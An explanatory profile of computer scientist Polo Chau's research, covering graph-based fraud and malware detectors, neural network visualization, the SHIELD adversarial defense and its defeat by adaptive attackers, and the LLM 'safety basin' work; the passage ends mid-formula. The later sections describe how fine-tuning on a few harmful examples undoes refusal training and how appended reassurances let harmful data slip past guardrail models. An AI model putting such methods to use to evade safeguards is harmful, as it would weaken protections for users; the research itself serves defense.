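# Duen Horng "Polo" Chau: his path from Carnegie Mellon to Georgia Tech, and his research

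## Who is Polo Chau, and how did he become a researcher?

Duen Horng "Polo" Chau is a computer scientist and professor in the School of Computational Science and Engineering at the Georgia Institute of Technology (Georgia Tech) in Atlanta. He first became known for software that finds fraudsters and malicious files in very large networks of data. His research group, the Polo Club of Data Science, now builds interactive visual tools that help people see what neural networks have learned and where those networks can fail.

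### The ideas behind his work

A graph here is a network of items (nodes) and the links (edges) between them. In *Data & Visual Analytics*, the opening slides of a Georgia Tech course, Chau (2013) gave everyday examples: the web, with 50 billion pages; Facebook, which then had 800 million users; 250 million scholarly articles that cite one another; and records of who calls whom and who buys what. Graph mining means using a computer to find patterns, groups or suspicious items in such a network, which is usually too big for anyone to look through.

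Much of Chau's early graph mining relies on guilt by association, which means judging an unknown item by the known items connected to it. For example, a web page that trades links with known spam pages is probably spam too. Belief propagation is an algorithm for calculating such judgments. It keeps an estimate for every node, such as how likely a page is to be spam, and updates it using messages exchanged between neighboring nodes.

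Suppose, to use invented numbers, that linked pages are of the same kind 80% of the time, and that one page is currently estimated to have a 90% chance of being spam. Its message to an unknown neighbor then gives a 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74 probability of spam. With no other evidence, the estimate for the neighbor moves from 50% to 74%, and a second, equally suspicious neighboring page would raise it to about 89%. The neighbor then sends its own messages, and the rounds continue until the estimates settle, which they may not. Chau explained in his doctoral thesis, *Data Mining Meets HCI* (2012), that the method is exact when the graph is a tree and only approximate when it contains loops, as most real networks do. Its running time grows in proportion to the number of edges, which is fast by the standards of the field but still slow when there are billions of them.

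Human-computer interaction (HCI) is the study and design of how people use computers. Visual analytics combines HCI with automatic analysis. For example, a computer might mark unusual delays on a delivery company's map, and a dispatcher would click on them to find out what happened.

Readers need a few more terms to follow Chau's later work. A neural network is a model made of layers of simple connected units, and training adjusts the strengths of the connections (the weights) to fit a set of data. Phone photo albums use neural networks to recognize faces. Interpretability is research into what a trained model has learned and why it gives a particular output, for instance whether a dog detector responds to the dog or to the lawn behind it. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model gets it wrong. For example, the model might label a photo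 a toaster when people still see a dog. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller set of data, as when a company adapts a general chatbot with its own customer-service records.

### From Hong Kong to Carnegie Mellon

Chau studied information engineering at the Chinese University of Hong Kong and graduated with honors in 2004. According to his CV, his final-year project was on online auction fraud detection, with Soung-Chang Liew as advisor. In a 2018 Georgia Tech profile, *Polo Chau Finds Inspiration at the Intersection of Usability and Data Mining*, he recalled that during the project he had found suspicious patterns in the transactions of some buyers and sellers but "could not figure out the technique to find the bad guys."

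It also bothered Chau that teachers in computing classes often graded students on whether a system worked correctly but not on whether anyone could use it. He had grown up designing posters and websites as a hobby, and was also interested in engineering and computer science. In a 2022 interview for Georgia Tech's *Faces of Research*, he said human-computer interaction (HCI) appealed to him because it combined computing, design and psychology. The field was not well known when he was a student. He came across it near the end of his degree, while searching the web for a program that covered both design and computing, and Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh offered him a place. He completed its Master of Human-Computer Interaction in August 2005.

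Chau took the auction fraud problem with him. He thought somebody at Carnegie Mellon would know how to catch the fraudsters, so he wrote to three people. Only Christos Faloutsos, a professor who was working on algorithms for large graphs, replied. Chau proposed an independent study, and Faloutsos agreed at once. Chau calls this coincidental, and he does seem to have had some luck. Auction fraud leaves traces in who trades with whom, so a specialist in graphs was about the best person who could have replied.

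Chau and Faloutsos wrote a workshop paper, Chau's first submission, and Faloutsos stayed up with him until three in the morning to finish it. Chau told Georgia Tech he was amazed because he knew professors did not normally do this. The earliest paper on his CV is "Fraud Detection in Electronic Auction," by Chau and Faloutsos, from a web mining workshop in Porto in October 2005. The same line of work led to NetProbe, his system for detecting fraud on eBay.

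### Feldspar and the work with Brad Myers

Chau continued interface research when he took up graphs. Between 2006 and 2008 he coauthored eight conference papers with Brad Myers, an HCI professor at Carnegie Mellon. Several dealt with physical input, such as entering text on a mobile phone with a tiny joystick or operating controls on a steering wheel with the thumbs. Others dealt with software that automatically generates interfaces for household appliances, or that answers users' questions about why it did something. In his thesis Chau thanked Myers and four younger collaborators from these projects for confirming his passion for research.

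Chau is the first author of only one of the eight papers, *What to do when search fails* (Chau, Myers and Faulring, 2008). It presents Feldspar, a program for finding things on one's own computer. Feldspar is meant for the common case where people forget a file's name and location but remember related details, such as who sent it or where they met that person. An ordinary search box is of little help here, because the file may not contain those details.

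A Feldspar user builds a query by linking such associations one at a time. The paper's example is finding the file from the person whom the user met at an event in May. The query goes from the events in May to the people at them, and then to the files that came from those people. The program collects the associations from the computer beforehand and answers the query in real time. In his 2008 conference talk, also titled *What to Do When Search Fails*, Chau presented these chains as an imitation of how human memory retrieves things.

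Chau and his two coauthors then ran a user study comparing Feldspar with conventional browsing and searching. They concluded that it was easy to use and "might be faster" for this kind of task. Feldspar is meant for people who remember the associations but not the name, so an advantage there would be little evidence of one on the many occasions when people remember the name.

Linked files, people and events form a graph, though a small and personal one. Chau listed Feldspar among his thesis keywords, even though none of the chapters is about the program. In both Feldspar and the thesis, a person follows links to something that would be hard to find directly, but the networks in the thesis are millions of times larger than anyone's desktop.

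### Two fellowships from Symantec

By 2008 Chau was a doctoral student in Carnegie Mellon's Machine Learning Department. Symantec, the company behind Norton antivirus software, funded part of his training through a research fellowship, which he held in 2008–09 and 2009–10. According to his CV, he was one of two recipients the first time and one of three the second.

When Symantec (2009) announced the second award, it promised each fellow full tuition and fees, a stipend, and a mentor from its research laboratory who would also guide the student during summer internships. The fellows could also use data from the company's worldwide network for sensing security threats. This may have been the most useful benefit for a student of very large graphs, since few universities could have collected anything comparable. Symantec said Chau's work as an intern had contributed to its reputation-based approach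 to malware, in which the software judges a file by what is known about it across many computers and not only by its contents. A press release is not a neutral source, but the collaboration did produce Polonium, the malware detector in Chau's thesis. Its graph of machines and files was the largest he analyzed in the thesis.

### The argument of the thesis

Chau received an M.S. in machine learning in May 2010 and his Ph.D. in August 2012. In his thesis, "Data Mining Meets HCI: Making Sense of Large Graphs," he argues for combining data mining with human-computer interaction. Researchers in both fields had spent years extracting useful information from data but had borrowed little from each other.

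Chau began with the limits of human working memory, which the psychologist George Miller estimated can hold roughly seven items. The phone-call network that Chau studied had 30 million numbers and 260 million calls, and it was the smallest of the four graphs he listed in his introduction. His point depends little on the exact figure of seven, because a single paper in a citation network can have hundreds of neighbors, and nobody can keep that many in mind at once.

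He made the main argument through an invented analyst, Jane, who works for a telecommunications company and wants to find odd behavior among its millions of customers. Jane first draws the whole network, but she gets a mass of overlapping dots and lines, which visualization researchers call a hairball, and doesn't know where to start. She then tries data mining, running several anomaly detection methods to find customers who differ sharply from the rest. The methods flag and rank a handful of customers, but she can't tell from the results why those customers are unusual.

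Jane now goes back to pictures, but only of the flagged customers. The first four have been calling one another heavily, so each is linked to all the others, a pattern she has rarely seen. She then expands the neighborhood of the last customer on the list and sees a star with that customer at the center. This customer looks like a telemarketer who makes many calls.

In the story, Jane needs both automatic and interactive methods, so Chau divides the work between them. Automatic methods can summarize, group and classify millions of nodes and suggest where to look. Interactive methods, as he described them, handled thousands of nodes at most, but they let a person explore, ask follow-up questions and arrive at an explanation. Jane can't start from the picture because it contains too much, and the algorithm's ranked list later gives her no grounds for deciding whether a customer is a criminal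 or merely busy.

The rest of the thesis addresses three practical questions:

- **Where should an analyst start?** Chau's answer was "attention routing," the use of anomaly detection to steer people toward the parts of a graph that do not behave normally. NetProbe and Polonium were his examples.
- **Where should the analyst go next?** Here he proposed that person and machine take turns. In Apolo, his tool for exploring networks such as citations, the user marks a few relevant items and the software recommends others.
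- **How can any of this work on graphs that do not fit on one computer?** He spread the computation over many machines, and he helped to develop an approximate form of belief propagation that ran twice as fast as the standard version with equal or better accuracy.

OPAvion, one of the systems, is a fairly concrete example of what he meant by having both in one place. Before the analyst starts, hundreds of machines do the slow work of computing statistics and searching for patterns across the entire graph. The analyst's computer then keeps a sample of a million nodes, small enough to draw and explore without waiting.

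Chau summed this up in a motto, "Machine for Attention Routing, Human for Interaction." He offered it as a complement to an older rule of visualization design, "Overview first, zoom and filter, then details-on-demand," from a time when data sets were much smaller. He objected to starting with an overview because there is no good way to divide up most massive graphs to make one. With Apolo, people start from a few items they care about and build outward.

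Jane's story describes a real difficulty, but it is fictional and shows only that the two kinds of tool can fill each other's gaps. Measurement is needed to show that a combined system beats a competent analyst who has one good tool. The thesis includes some, such as a user study in which people found more relevant articles with Apolo than with Google Scholar. The argument also applies much more to some of the systems than to others. Apolo depends on a person at every step, while Polonium, once Symantec had built it into its antivirus products, supplied file reputations automatically and on an enormous scale. Polonium's success is therefore good evidence for graph mining but weaker evidence for combining graph mining with HCI.

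Chau's thesis committee spanned data mining and HCI. Faloutsos chaired it, Jason Hong and Aniket "Niki" Kittur were co-chairs, and the fourth member was Jiawei Han, a data mining researcher at the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign. Chau thanked Hong and Kittur especially for their ideas on HCI. He regarded the three chairs as joint advisors and wrote that having three was "an amazing experience." Carnegie Mellon's School of Computer Science gave the thesis an honorable mention in its dissertation award.

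His interface research helped him again when he looked for a job. He thanked four people for championing him in the search, and two of them, Jacob Wobbrock and Andrew Ko, had been his co-authors on the papers with Myers. He joined Georgia Tech in August 2012 as an assistant professor in the School of Computational Science and Engineering. He told Georgia Tech that the choice had been easy because people there collaborated and kept their office doors open, and his research needed colleagues from more than one field. That December he also took an adjunct post in the School of Interactive Computing.

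## How did his graph mining find fraud and malware?

Chau's three main detectors, NetProbe, Polonium and AESOP, all use belief propagation. They differ in which items they link and in what a link implies about those items.

### NetProbe and the accomplices on eBay

Auction fraud was the most common internet crime when Chau was studying it. According to *NetProbe* (Pandit, Chau and colleagues, 2007), it accounted for 63% of the previous year's complaints to the US federal center for internet crime, and the average loss was $385. Auction sites relied mainly on users rating one another after each trade. A fraudster could build a good rating through bogus trades, then take payment for an expensive television and never send it.

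Chau, Pandit and Faloutsos (2006) proposed a forerunner of NetProbe in *Detecting Fraudulent Personalities in Networks of Online Auctioneers*. Their work suggested that fraudsters avoid the obvious pattern, a clique of crooked accounts that all trade with one another. One likely reason is that a site that catches one member can easily find and close the other accounts.

Fraudsters instead divide their accounts into two roles. They use fraud accounts to cheat people, and accomplice accounts to trade normally with honest users, earn good ratings, and raise the fraud accounts' ratings by trading with them. When a fraud is discovered, the site closes the fraud account, but the accomplice accounts stay open and can be used to help the next one. The trades between the two kinds of account form a near-bipartite core in the graph, in which two groups of accounts have many links between them and few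 links inside either group.

Pandit and colleagues expressed this pattern as a table of probabilities. Each row shows how likely an account is to be of each type, given one neighbor's type.

| Neighbor | Fraudster | Accomplice | Honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudster | 5% | 90% | 5% |
| Accomplice | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| Honest | 5% | 47.5% | 47.5% |

This differs from ordinary guilt by association because a link to a fraudster suggests that an account is an accomplice rather than another fraudster. The researchers set these numbers by intuition and left learning them from data to future work.

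NetProbe needs no known fraudsters to begin. Every account starts equally likely to be any of the three types, so the first message from a neighbor is the average of the three rows, which is 20% fraudster, 49% accomplice and 31% honest. After one round, every account therefore looks most like an accomplice. In later rounds, these apparent accomplices make their neighbors look more like fraudsters or honest accounts, depending on how the links are arranged. Inside a core, NetProbe ends up labeling one side as fraudsters and the other as accomplices. Elsewhere in the graph, "honest" fits many accounts better.

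The team first tried NetProbe on artificial networks in which they had planted such cores. It found nearly all of their members, and almost always, more than 90% of the accounts it flagged belonged to a core. This is good evidence that the algorithm finds cores, but in this test the team assumed that fraudsters form them.

To test NetProbe on real data, the team collected feedback from eBay's public pages. Their software started with ten users, followed the links to everyone who had left feedback, and gathered the complete histories of 66,130 users in about three weeks. The graph had 795,320 links, and NetProbe labeled it in about six minutes on an ordinary workstation.

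The researchers had identified ten definite fraudsters by reading news reports and browsing the site. NetProbe labeled all ten correctly and showed the cores around them. Carnegie Mellon University reported that NetProbe also identified more than a dozen other probable fraudsters and several dozen apparent accomplices. Ten is a small sample, and without a comparison set of users known to be honest, the test could not measure how many innocent people NetProbe would flag as fraudsters.

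As a rough check, the team looked at each user's last 20 feedback ratings. On average, 2.56% were negative for accounts labeled as fraudsters, 1.6% for honest accounts and 0.84% for accomplices. The low figure for accomplices makes sense because their role is to look respectable. The gap between fraudsters and honest users is modest, but bad feedback comes only after a fraud, and Chau told the university that the team also wanted to "help people detect potential fraud before the fraud occurs." Pandit and colleagues acknowledged that NetProbe needed a larger and more objective test, perhaps with eBay's help. Chau later wrote that eBay had invited the team to visit and present the work.

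An auction site has new trades constantly, and recalculating the whole graph after each one would be too slow. The team's incremental version updates only the accounts within a few links of the new trade and keeps the estimates at the edge of that area fixed. In tests on artificial graphs, it ran nearly twice as fast and kept over 99% of the accuracy.

Fraudsters can also adapt. *Graph-Based Fraud Detection in the Face of Camouflage*, a 2017 paper, lists NetProbe among the leading methods that do not account for fraudsters disguising themselves. In the table of probabilities, an honest neighbor makes an account over nine times as likely to be honest as fraudulent, so a fraud account that also does plenty of genuine business might be harder to spot.

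### How Polonium judged a file

Chau did his malware work with Symantec. Antivirus software traditionally relied on signatures, patterns from malware that analysts had already seen. Symantec released nearly 1.8 million of them in 2008, but malware authors could evade them by altering a program slightly for each victim. In *Polonium* (2011), Chau, Nachenberg and colleagues instead judged a file by the computers it was on.

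Polonium's graph has a node for every file and every machine, and a link wherever a machine has a file. Good files should appear more often on well-kept machines, and bad files on machines with a poor record. Each node also has a prior, which is its estimated probability of being good before any messages arrive:

- **Known files:** 0.99 for files that Symantec's experts had labeled good and 0.01 for those labeled bad.
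- **Unknown files:** the prior rises with the number of machines that have the file, since popular files are usually legitimate.
- **Machines:** the prior is $e^{-k \times \text{reputation}}$, where $k$ is a constant that Symantec chose.

In the formula for machines, a higher "reputation" gives a lower prior. Symantec's patent on the method, *Inferring file and website reputations by belief propagation leveraging machine reputation*, gives an example in which "reputation" is the number of infections on a machine divided by the number of files it has reported, so a higher value means more infections per file. With $k$ set to 1,000, a machine with no infections has a prior of 1, and a machine with one infection per 1,000 files has a prior of 0.37.

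In standard belief propagation, the message from node $i$ to its neighbor $j$ is

$$m_{ij}(x_j) = \sum_{x_i} \phi(x_i)\,\psi_{ij}(x_i,x_j) \prod_{k \in N(i)\setminus j} m_{ki}(x_i)$$

Here $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the possible labels, good or bad, and $\phi$ is the prior. The edge weight $\psi$ says how well two labels go together on linked nodes. The product covers the messages to $i$ from all its neighbors except $j$, so that $j$'s own influence does not come straight back to it. A node's final estimate, or belief, is its prior multiplied by all its incoming messages:

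$$b_i(x_i) = c\,\phi(x_i) \prod_{j \in N(i)} m_{ji}(x_i)$$

The constant $c$ makes the probabilities of good and bad add up to 1.

In an invented example, an unknown file with a prior of 0.5 is on two machines, which have a 0.1 and a 0.2 probability of being good. Linked nodes match with weight 0.6 and differ with weight 0.4.

1. The message from the first machine is 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.42 for good, which leaves 0.58 for bad.
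2. The message from the second machine is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.44 for good and 0.56 for bad.
3. Multiplying by the prior gives 0.5 × 0.42 × 0.44 = 0.0924 for good and 0.5 × 0.58 × 0.56 = 0.1624 for bad.
4. The file's belief is 0.0924 / (0.0924 + 0.1624), or about 0.36.

One round has lowered the file from 0.5 to 0.36. With a cutoff of 0.5, Polonium would call it bad.

The real system used much weaker weights, 0.501 and 0.499, to preserve small differences between probabilities. With these weights, the two machines in the example would lower the file's probability only to 0.4986. But a popular file can be on thousands of machines, and their effects multiply. A thousand machines rated 0.1 would lower the probability to about 0.04. With the example's weights, 20 such machines would lower it below 0.002, and almost every popular file would end up extremely close to 0 or 1.

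Chau and colleagues also changed how information travels from files back to machines. When they used ordinary messages in both directions, the machines' estimates swung too far and distorted the files' estimates. They suspected that a machine's record was more reliable evidence about it than the files it held. Polonium therefore uses the files' estimates in the formula for the machine's reputation, which then influences the files' estimates in the next round.

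They also changed the stopping rule. Belief propagation usually stops when the estimates barely change, often by less than 0.00001, or after a set number of rounds. But estimates can settle on wrong answers, so Polonium stops when it no longer catches more malware at a fixed rate of false alarms. To measure this, it needs files with known labels, and the patent suggests treating perhaps 10% of them as unknown.

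### A graph with 37 billion links

The data came from Symantec customers who had volunteered to send anonymous reports about the programs on their computers. The reports collected between 2007 and early 2010 filled 60 terabytes. They produced a graph of nearly a billion nodes, made up of about 48 million machines and 903 million files, with 37 billion links between them. Chau and colleagues believed it was the largest graph of its kind ever published.

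Polonium ran on a single powerful server. The list of links took up over 200 gigabytes, so the team kept it on disk and arranged the calculation to read it in order. Files link only to machines and machines only to files, which let the team halve the work. One round still took about three hours.

The researchers set aside a tenth of the labeled files for testing. For files on at least four machines, Polonium caught 84.9% of the malware after one round and 87.1% after seven, while wrongly flagging 1% of the good files. They had expected the extra rounds to help mainly with rare files, but detection also improved for files on 256 or more machines. The six extra rounds took about 18 hours and added 2.2 percentage points, and the researchers noted that stopping after one round would be the simplest way to save time.

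Polonium did much worse on rare files. It caught 48% of the malware that appeared on only two or three machines, which the researchers called too low to be usable in practice. A file on two machines has only two pieces of evidence, so an error in either matters a great deal. The published accuracy figures also leave out the files that only one machine had reported, which numbered about 850 million, or 94% of the total. Some were harmless programs that Windows computers had customized during installation, but others were malware altered for a single victim. Signatures had become inadequate because of this kind of malware, so Polonium could only partly solve the problem.

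A 1% false positive rate would also be far too high for software that deleted files automatically, since it would mislabel 10,000 of every million good files as malware. Symantec used Polonium alongside other detectors, which the team expected to correct most of these errors.

Symantec deployed Polonium in August 2010. Its experts then sampled files that customers were encountering, labeled them by hand and compared the results. Polonium raised the detection rate of the company's existing methods by 10 percentage points, again at a 1% false positive rate. Although Symantec was evaluating its own product, this result is more persuasive than the laboratory figures because the files better represented what customers were facing at the time.

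Symantec holds US patent 8,341,745 on the method, granted on December 25, 2012. The patent lists as inventors Chau and Adam Wright, one of his Symantec co-authors on the Polonium paper.

The often-repeated claim that the technology protects 120 million people also comes from that paper. Chau and his co-authors wrote that Polonium was serving that many people at the end of September 2010 and had helped to answer more than a trillion queries about files. Chau repeated the figure in his 2012 thesis, and his web page still gave it in January 2026, now for Polonium and AESOP together. It is best read as a figure for 2010, because AESOP did not appear until four years later and Symantec's customer numbers have probably changed since then.

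### AESOP and the company that files keep

After moving to Georgia Tech, Chau returned to malware detection with Acar Tamersoy, also of Georgia Tech, and Kevin Roundy of Symantec. Polonium connected two files only through the machines that had them, so it could miss malware on machines that were not heavily infected. Their paper *Guilt by Association* (2014) presented AESOP, which looks for files that tend to appear together. They named it after the fabulist because of his moral that a man is known by the company he keeps.

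AESOP measures how strongly two files go together by dividing the number of machines that have both by the number that have either. A score above 0.5 counts as strong. Comparing every pair among millions of files would take too long, so AESOP uses MinHashing, which shuffles the list of machines at random and records, for each file, the first machine on the shuffled list that has it. The chance that two files get the same machine equals their score.

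AESOP repeats this 100 times, in ten batches of ten, and puts two files in the same bucket if they agree on all ten results in a batch. If $s$ is their score, the chance that they share at least one bucket is $1-(1-s^{10})^{10}$, which is about 1% for a score of 0.5 and 99% for a score of 0.9. A pair that scores 0.7 counts as strong but has only a 25% chance of sharing a bucket.

AESOP then uses the buckets in place of Polonium's machines. It links each file to its buckets, and belief propagation carries information from labeled files through the buckets to unlabeled ones. Linking the files directly would have produced billions of links, because most files in a bucket go together with most of the others. AESOP also uses much stronger weights than Polonium, 0.99 for matching labels and 0.01 for different ones.

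Tamersoy and colleagues tested AESOP on a 10% sample of Symantec's machines from November 6, 2013. They took 18,771 files that Symantec had not yet labeled but would label by the following February, and predicted the labels using only the November information. AESOP caught 99.6% of the malware with a false positive rate of 0.01%. A week after the sample date, Symantec's existing technology, which included Polonium, had still not labeled 79% of the bad files or 99% of the good ones. AESOP could therefore have identified most of the malware at least a week earlier.

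| | Polonium | AESOP |
|---|---|---|
| Files link to | Machines that have them | Buckets of files that appear together |
| Files in the graph | 903 million | 2.8 million |
| Files in the test | On at least 4 machines | On at least 5 machines and connected to a labeled file |
| Malware caught | 87.1% | 99.6% |
| Good files wrongly flagged | 1% | 0.01% |

AESOP's results look far better, but it had an easier set of files to judge. The team first removed files found on four or fewer machines, which left 43 million. About 94% of these then dropped out of the graph because nothing connected them to a labeled file. The main test also had only 774 bad files, of which AESOP missed three, and about 18,000 good files, so a false positive rate of 0.01% allows just one false alarm. AESOP seems to have been very accurate on the files it could judge, but it couldn't judge most of the sample.

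Tamersoy and colleagues thought this was the right trade-off. They argued that even a 0.1% false positive rate is too high for software that removes files from people's computers, because deleting the wrong file can make a machine unusable. They planned to feed AESOP's scores into Insight, the Symantec system that already used Polonium's. Symantec did deploy AESOP, according to Chau's web page.

### Apolo, where the user supplies the examples

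Chau also used belief propagation to explore graphs, not just to find wrongdoers. He and his three thesis advisors built Apolo for this purpose and presented it at the CHI conference on human-computer interaction in 2011. It was the clearest example of the partnership between person and machine that he argued for in his thesis.

Someone using Apolo to learn about a new subject might start from a single article. Chau's demonstration started from "The Cost Structure of Sensemaking," a paper on how people organize information. Users mark articles as examples and can sort them into groups, which Apolo shows in different colors. Apolo then uses belief propagation to follow citation links from these examples and find other articles that may belong with them.

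The user's examples serve the same purpose as the labeled files in Polonium, but the labels can be any groups the user finds helpful, and an article can belong partly to several. Because the suggestions depend on what the user has marked, two people who start from the same article can build quite different maps, perhaps one about psychology and the other about software.

Apolo outperformed Google Scholar in a user study, but the study compared two complete tools, so it is hard to say how much of the benefit came from belief propagation and how much from being able to arrange articles on a screen. Apolo was also a major visualization component in a project by DARPA, the US defense research agency, to detect insider threats in government and the military, which was closer to Chau's earlier work.

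## What has his group learned about how neural networks work and fail?

The analyst in Chau's thesis learned nothing from a picture of her whole network because it contained too much. Large neural networks pose a similar problem because they can have hundreds of thousands of neurons. To help people explore them, Minsuk Kahng, a doctoral student in Chau's group at Georgia Tech, led the work with Facebook (now Meta) on ActiVis (2017). Its table has a row for each input and a column for each neuron, and shows how strongly each neuron responds to each input. Chau lists ActiVis as deployed on Meta's machine learning platform, which a quarter of the company's engineers used.

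### Summit and the hands in the fish photos

Fred Hohman, another doctoral student, led the work on Summit, which summarizes what a network has learned about a whole class of images, such as all photos of white wolves. Hohman, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Summit*, applied it to InceptionV1, an image classifier that had learned 1,000 classes from 1.2 million images. They treated each of its channels, which respond to one kind of feature anywhere in an image, as a neuron. Summit works in five steps:

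1. **Find the most active channels.** For each image, Summit takes every channel's highest activation. In each layer it records the strongest channels until they make up 3% of the layer's total. If 500 channels were equally active, that would be 15 of them.
2. **Count them.** It adds up how many images in the class put each channel on the list.
3. **Measure influence.** It calculates how much each channel contributes to each channel in the next layer. For every receiving channel it records the five largest contributors, and again counts these over all the images.
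4. **Build a graph.** The channels become nodes, and the influence counts become the weights of the edges.
5. **Keep the important part.** Summit ranks the nodes with personalized PageRank and keeps the top few in each layer.

PageRank, the algorithm behind Google's early web rankings, scores a node by how often a walker following links at random would land on it. In the personalized version, the walker also sometimes jumps to preferred nodes, which in Summit are the channels most often active for the class. A channel can score highly because it is often active itself or because it has strong links to other important channels. Each node's result depends on its neighbors, as it does with belief propagation in Chau's malware work.

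InceptionV1 was good at recognizing tench, a yellow-brown fish. But the early layers of the tench graph had many channels for fingers, hands and people, and none for fish or water. The first fish channels appeared in a middle layer, and they responded only to the body and scales. Hohman and colleagues then looked at the original photos and found that most showed a person holding the fish. The graph for lionfish, which people rarely hold because their spines are venomous, had no channels for people.

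The lionfish comparison makes this explanation convincing. The graph shows which features are active together and feed into one another, but not how often the network would fail on a tench that nobody was holding. Testing the network on photos of tench in water would measure that.

Summit also needed some human judgment. Hohman and colleagues found five channels that looked important for many classes but responded to irrelevant things, such as the frame of the image, so they removed those channels and reran the whole analysis. They had shown Summit to researchers in industry and government, but had only planned long-term studies of whether it helped people with their own models.

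### SHIELD and its re-test

The group also studied failures that attackers cause deliberately. Nilaksh Das led the work with Intel on SHIELD, which defends against adversarial examples using JPEG image compression.

JPEG divides an image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and describes each block as a mixture of patterns, from smooth shading to very fine detail. It then rounds the fine detail most heavily, because people hardly notice it. Adversarial changes are often meant to be invisible too, and they tend to add a lot of fine detail, so the rounding removes much of what they add.

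An attacker who knew the compression level could adapt the attack to it. In *Shield*, Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues (2018) therefore chose one of four levels at random for each block of an image. Heavy compression also makes normal images harder to classify, so they retrained the classifier on compressed images, a step they called "vaccination." They trained four such models, one for each level, and classified images by majority vote.

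They tested SHIELD on 50,000 images, using two attacks that make very small changes and two that make larger ones. The table shows how many images the classifier got right.

| Images | No defense | Plain JPEG, light compression | SHIELD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 76% | 75% | 72% |
| Small changes | 10% | 74% | 72% |
| Larger changes | 7–18% | 45–55% | 59–66% |

Plain JPEG compression recovered 98% of the accuracy lost to one of the subtler attacks, and SHIELD's own figure was 94%. Das and colleagues reported the higher figure as their methods eliminating "up to 98%" of attacks. Randomization, retraining and voting helped only against attacks that made larger changes to the images. SHIELD compressed all 50,000 images in about two and a half minutes, and speed matters for uses such as self-driving cars.

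In these tests, however, the attacker didn't know about the defense. *The Efficacy of SHIELD under Different Threat Models* (Cornelius, Das and colleagues, 2019) tested SHIELD against attackers who knew about it. Cory Cornelius of Intel led the re-test, and his five coauthors, including Das and Chau, had all worked on SHIELD.

The strongest attacker knew everything about SHIELD, including its models' weights, and designed the changes to survive compression at all four levels. SHIELD then classified only 17 of 1,000 altered images correctly. It gave 643 of them the label the attacker wanted, even though the team had chosen the label that seemed least likely for each original image. An attacker with only one of the four models could still reduce accuracy to about 20%.

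Keeping the weights secret helped only partly. An attacker who knew the method and had to train substitute models could not make the model predict a chosen label, but still reduced its accuracy from 63% to 21%.

One weakness was that the team had retrained all four models from the same original, so they were too alike. When Cornelius and colleagues trained them separately from scratch, the strongest attacker forced a chosen label 48.9% of the time, down from 64.3%, but accuracy was still only 2.2%.

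Cornelius also found a mistake in the original evaluation. The code cropped images to their center, which researchers normally do only in training, and the attacks had not accounted for this. The cropping contributed significantly to the protection reported in 2018, so those results overstate what randomized compression can do by itself. To their credit, SHIELD's creators helped publish this finding.

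### The safety basin

In 2023 the group extended its work on defense to language models with LLM Self Defense, in which a model checks its own output for harmful content. ShengYun (Anthony) Peng, a doctoral student, then led a study with IBM on how changing a model's weights affects its safety. Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, but earlier researchers had found that fine-tuning on just ten harmful examples could undo this training.

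Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, moved all of a model's weights in a random direction, a little at a time, and measured its safety at each point:

$$f(\alpha) = S(\theta + \alpha \hat{d})$$

Here $\theta$ is the original weights, $\hat{d}$ is the direction, scaled to the size of the weights in each layer, and $\alpha$ is the distance moved along it. $S$ is the attack success rate, the percentage of harmful requests that the model fails to refuse. The team used 80 requests and detected refusals by looking for typical refusal phrases.

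Small shifts in the models' weights barely affected safety, but beyond a certain distance, safety collapsed almost all at once. A plot of attack success shows a flat floor with steep walls, which Peng and colleagues named the "safety basin." By contrast, the models' ability to answer questions on subjects such as math and history declined gradually as the weights moved away from their original values.

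They found basins in versions of LLaMA2, LLaMA3, Mistral and Vicuna, all popular open models at the time, and called the phenomenon universal among such models. That is a strong claim to base on a handful of mostly small models. Other researchers have taken up the idea. *AsFT* (2025), a paper on safer fine-tuning, formally defines the basin as the shifts, within set limits, that keep the attack success rate at or below a threshold.

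Peng and colleagues also proposed a score called VISAGE:

$$\text{VISAGE} = \mathbb{E}_{\alpha \sim U(-0.5,\,0.5)}\left[S_{\max} - S(\alpha)\right], \quad S < S_{\max}$$

$S_{\max}$ is 100%, the worst possible attack success rate. If the rates at three sampled points were 0%, 10% and 50%, the safety margins would be 100, 90 and 50, and the score would be their average, 80. The actual scores are averages over three random directions. VISAGE leaves out points where safety has failed completely, so it measures the basin's depth, not its width. The team suggested measuring width in future work.

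The basin may explain why fine-tuning is risky. The researchers fine-tuned LLaMA2 on 100 harmful examples and saved the weights after each pass through the data. Each pass moved the model further from where it started, until it left the basin. Its attack success rate rose from 0.2% to 95.4%, and fine-tuning on just ten harmful examples raised it to 85.2%. When they added 100 safe examples to the 100 harmful ones, the model stayed inside the basin and the rate stayed at 0.2%.

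They also argued that VISAGE can predict this risk before any fine-tuning. LLaMA2 scored 85 and Vicuna 73, and LLaMA2 held up slightly better. After fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, Vicuna's attack success rate was 89.2%, four points higher than LLaMA2's. This comparison is weak evidence that the score is predictive, because it involves two models that both became thoroughly unsafe.

Using random directions is also a problem because, with billions of weights, a random direction is almost certainly nearly perpendicular to the one that fine-tuning takes. A model could therefore withstand large random shifts and still be close to the edge in the direction of fine-tuning.

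One possible benefit of small random shifts in the weights was that they stopped some jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals), so shifting the weights before each answer might work as a simple defense. But Peng and colleagues warned that attackers could design prompts that work on many shifted versions at once. SHIELD's random compression had failed in much the same way.

### Keeping a model safe during fine-tuning

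Peng also led the follow-up, *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* (2025), which deals with companies that fine-tune a model on customer data, some of which may be harmful. A company can check each training example with a guardrail model, a separate model that labels text as safe or unsafe, and discard the unsafe ones.

Filtering works fairly well, but a single response can contain both safe and harmful passages. When the researchers added a misleading reassurance to the end of harmful responses, one guardrail model missed 34% of them, up from 3%. In one test, the model fine-tuned on the data that got through gave safe responses to only 15% of harmful requests, compared with 79% without the added reassurance.

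Peng's team instead had the guardrail model score each response as it unfolded, every five tokens (words or pieces of words). The score $v$ runs from 0 for unsafe to 1 for safe, and it determines how the model learns from that passage:

$$L = \sum_t \left[\,v_t\,L_{\text{imitate}}(t) + (1-v_t)\,\lambda\,L_{\text{stay}}(t)\right]$$

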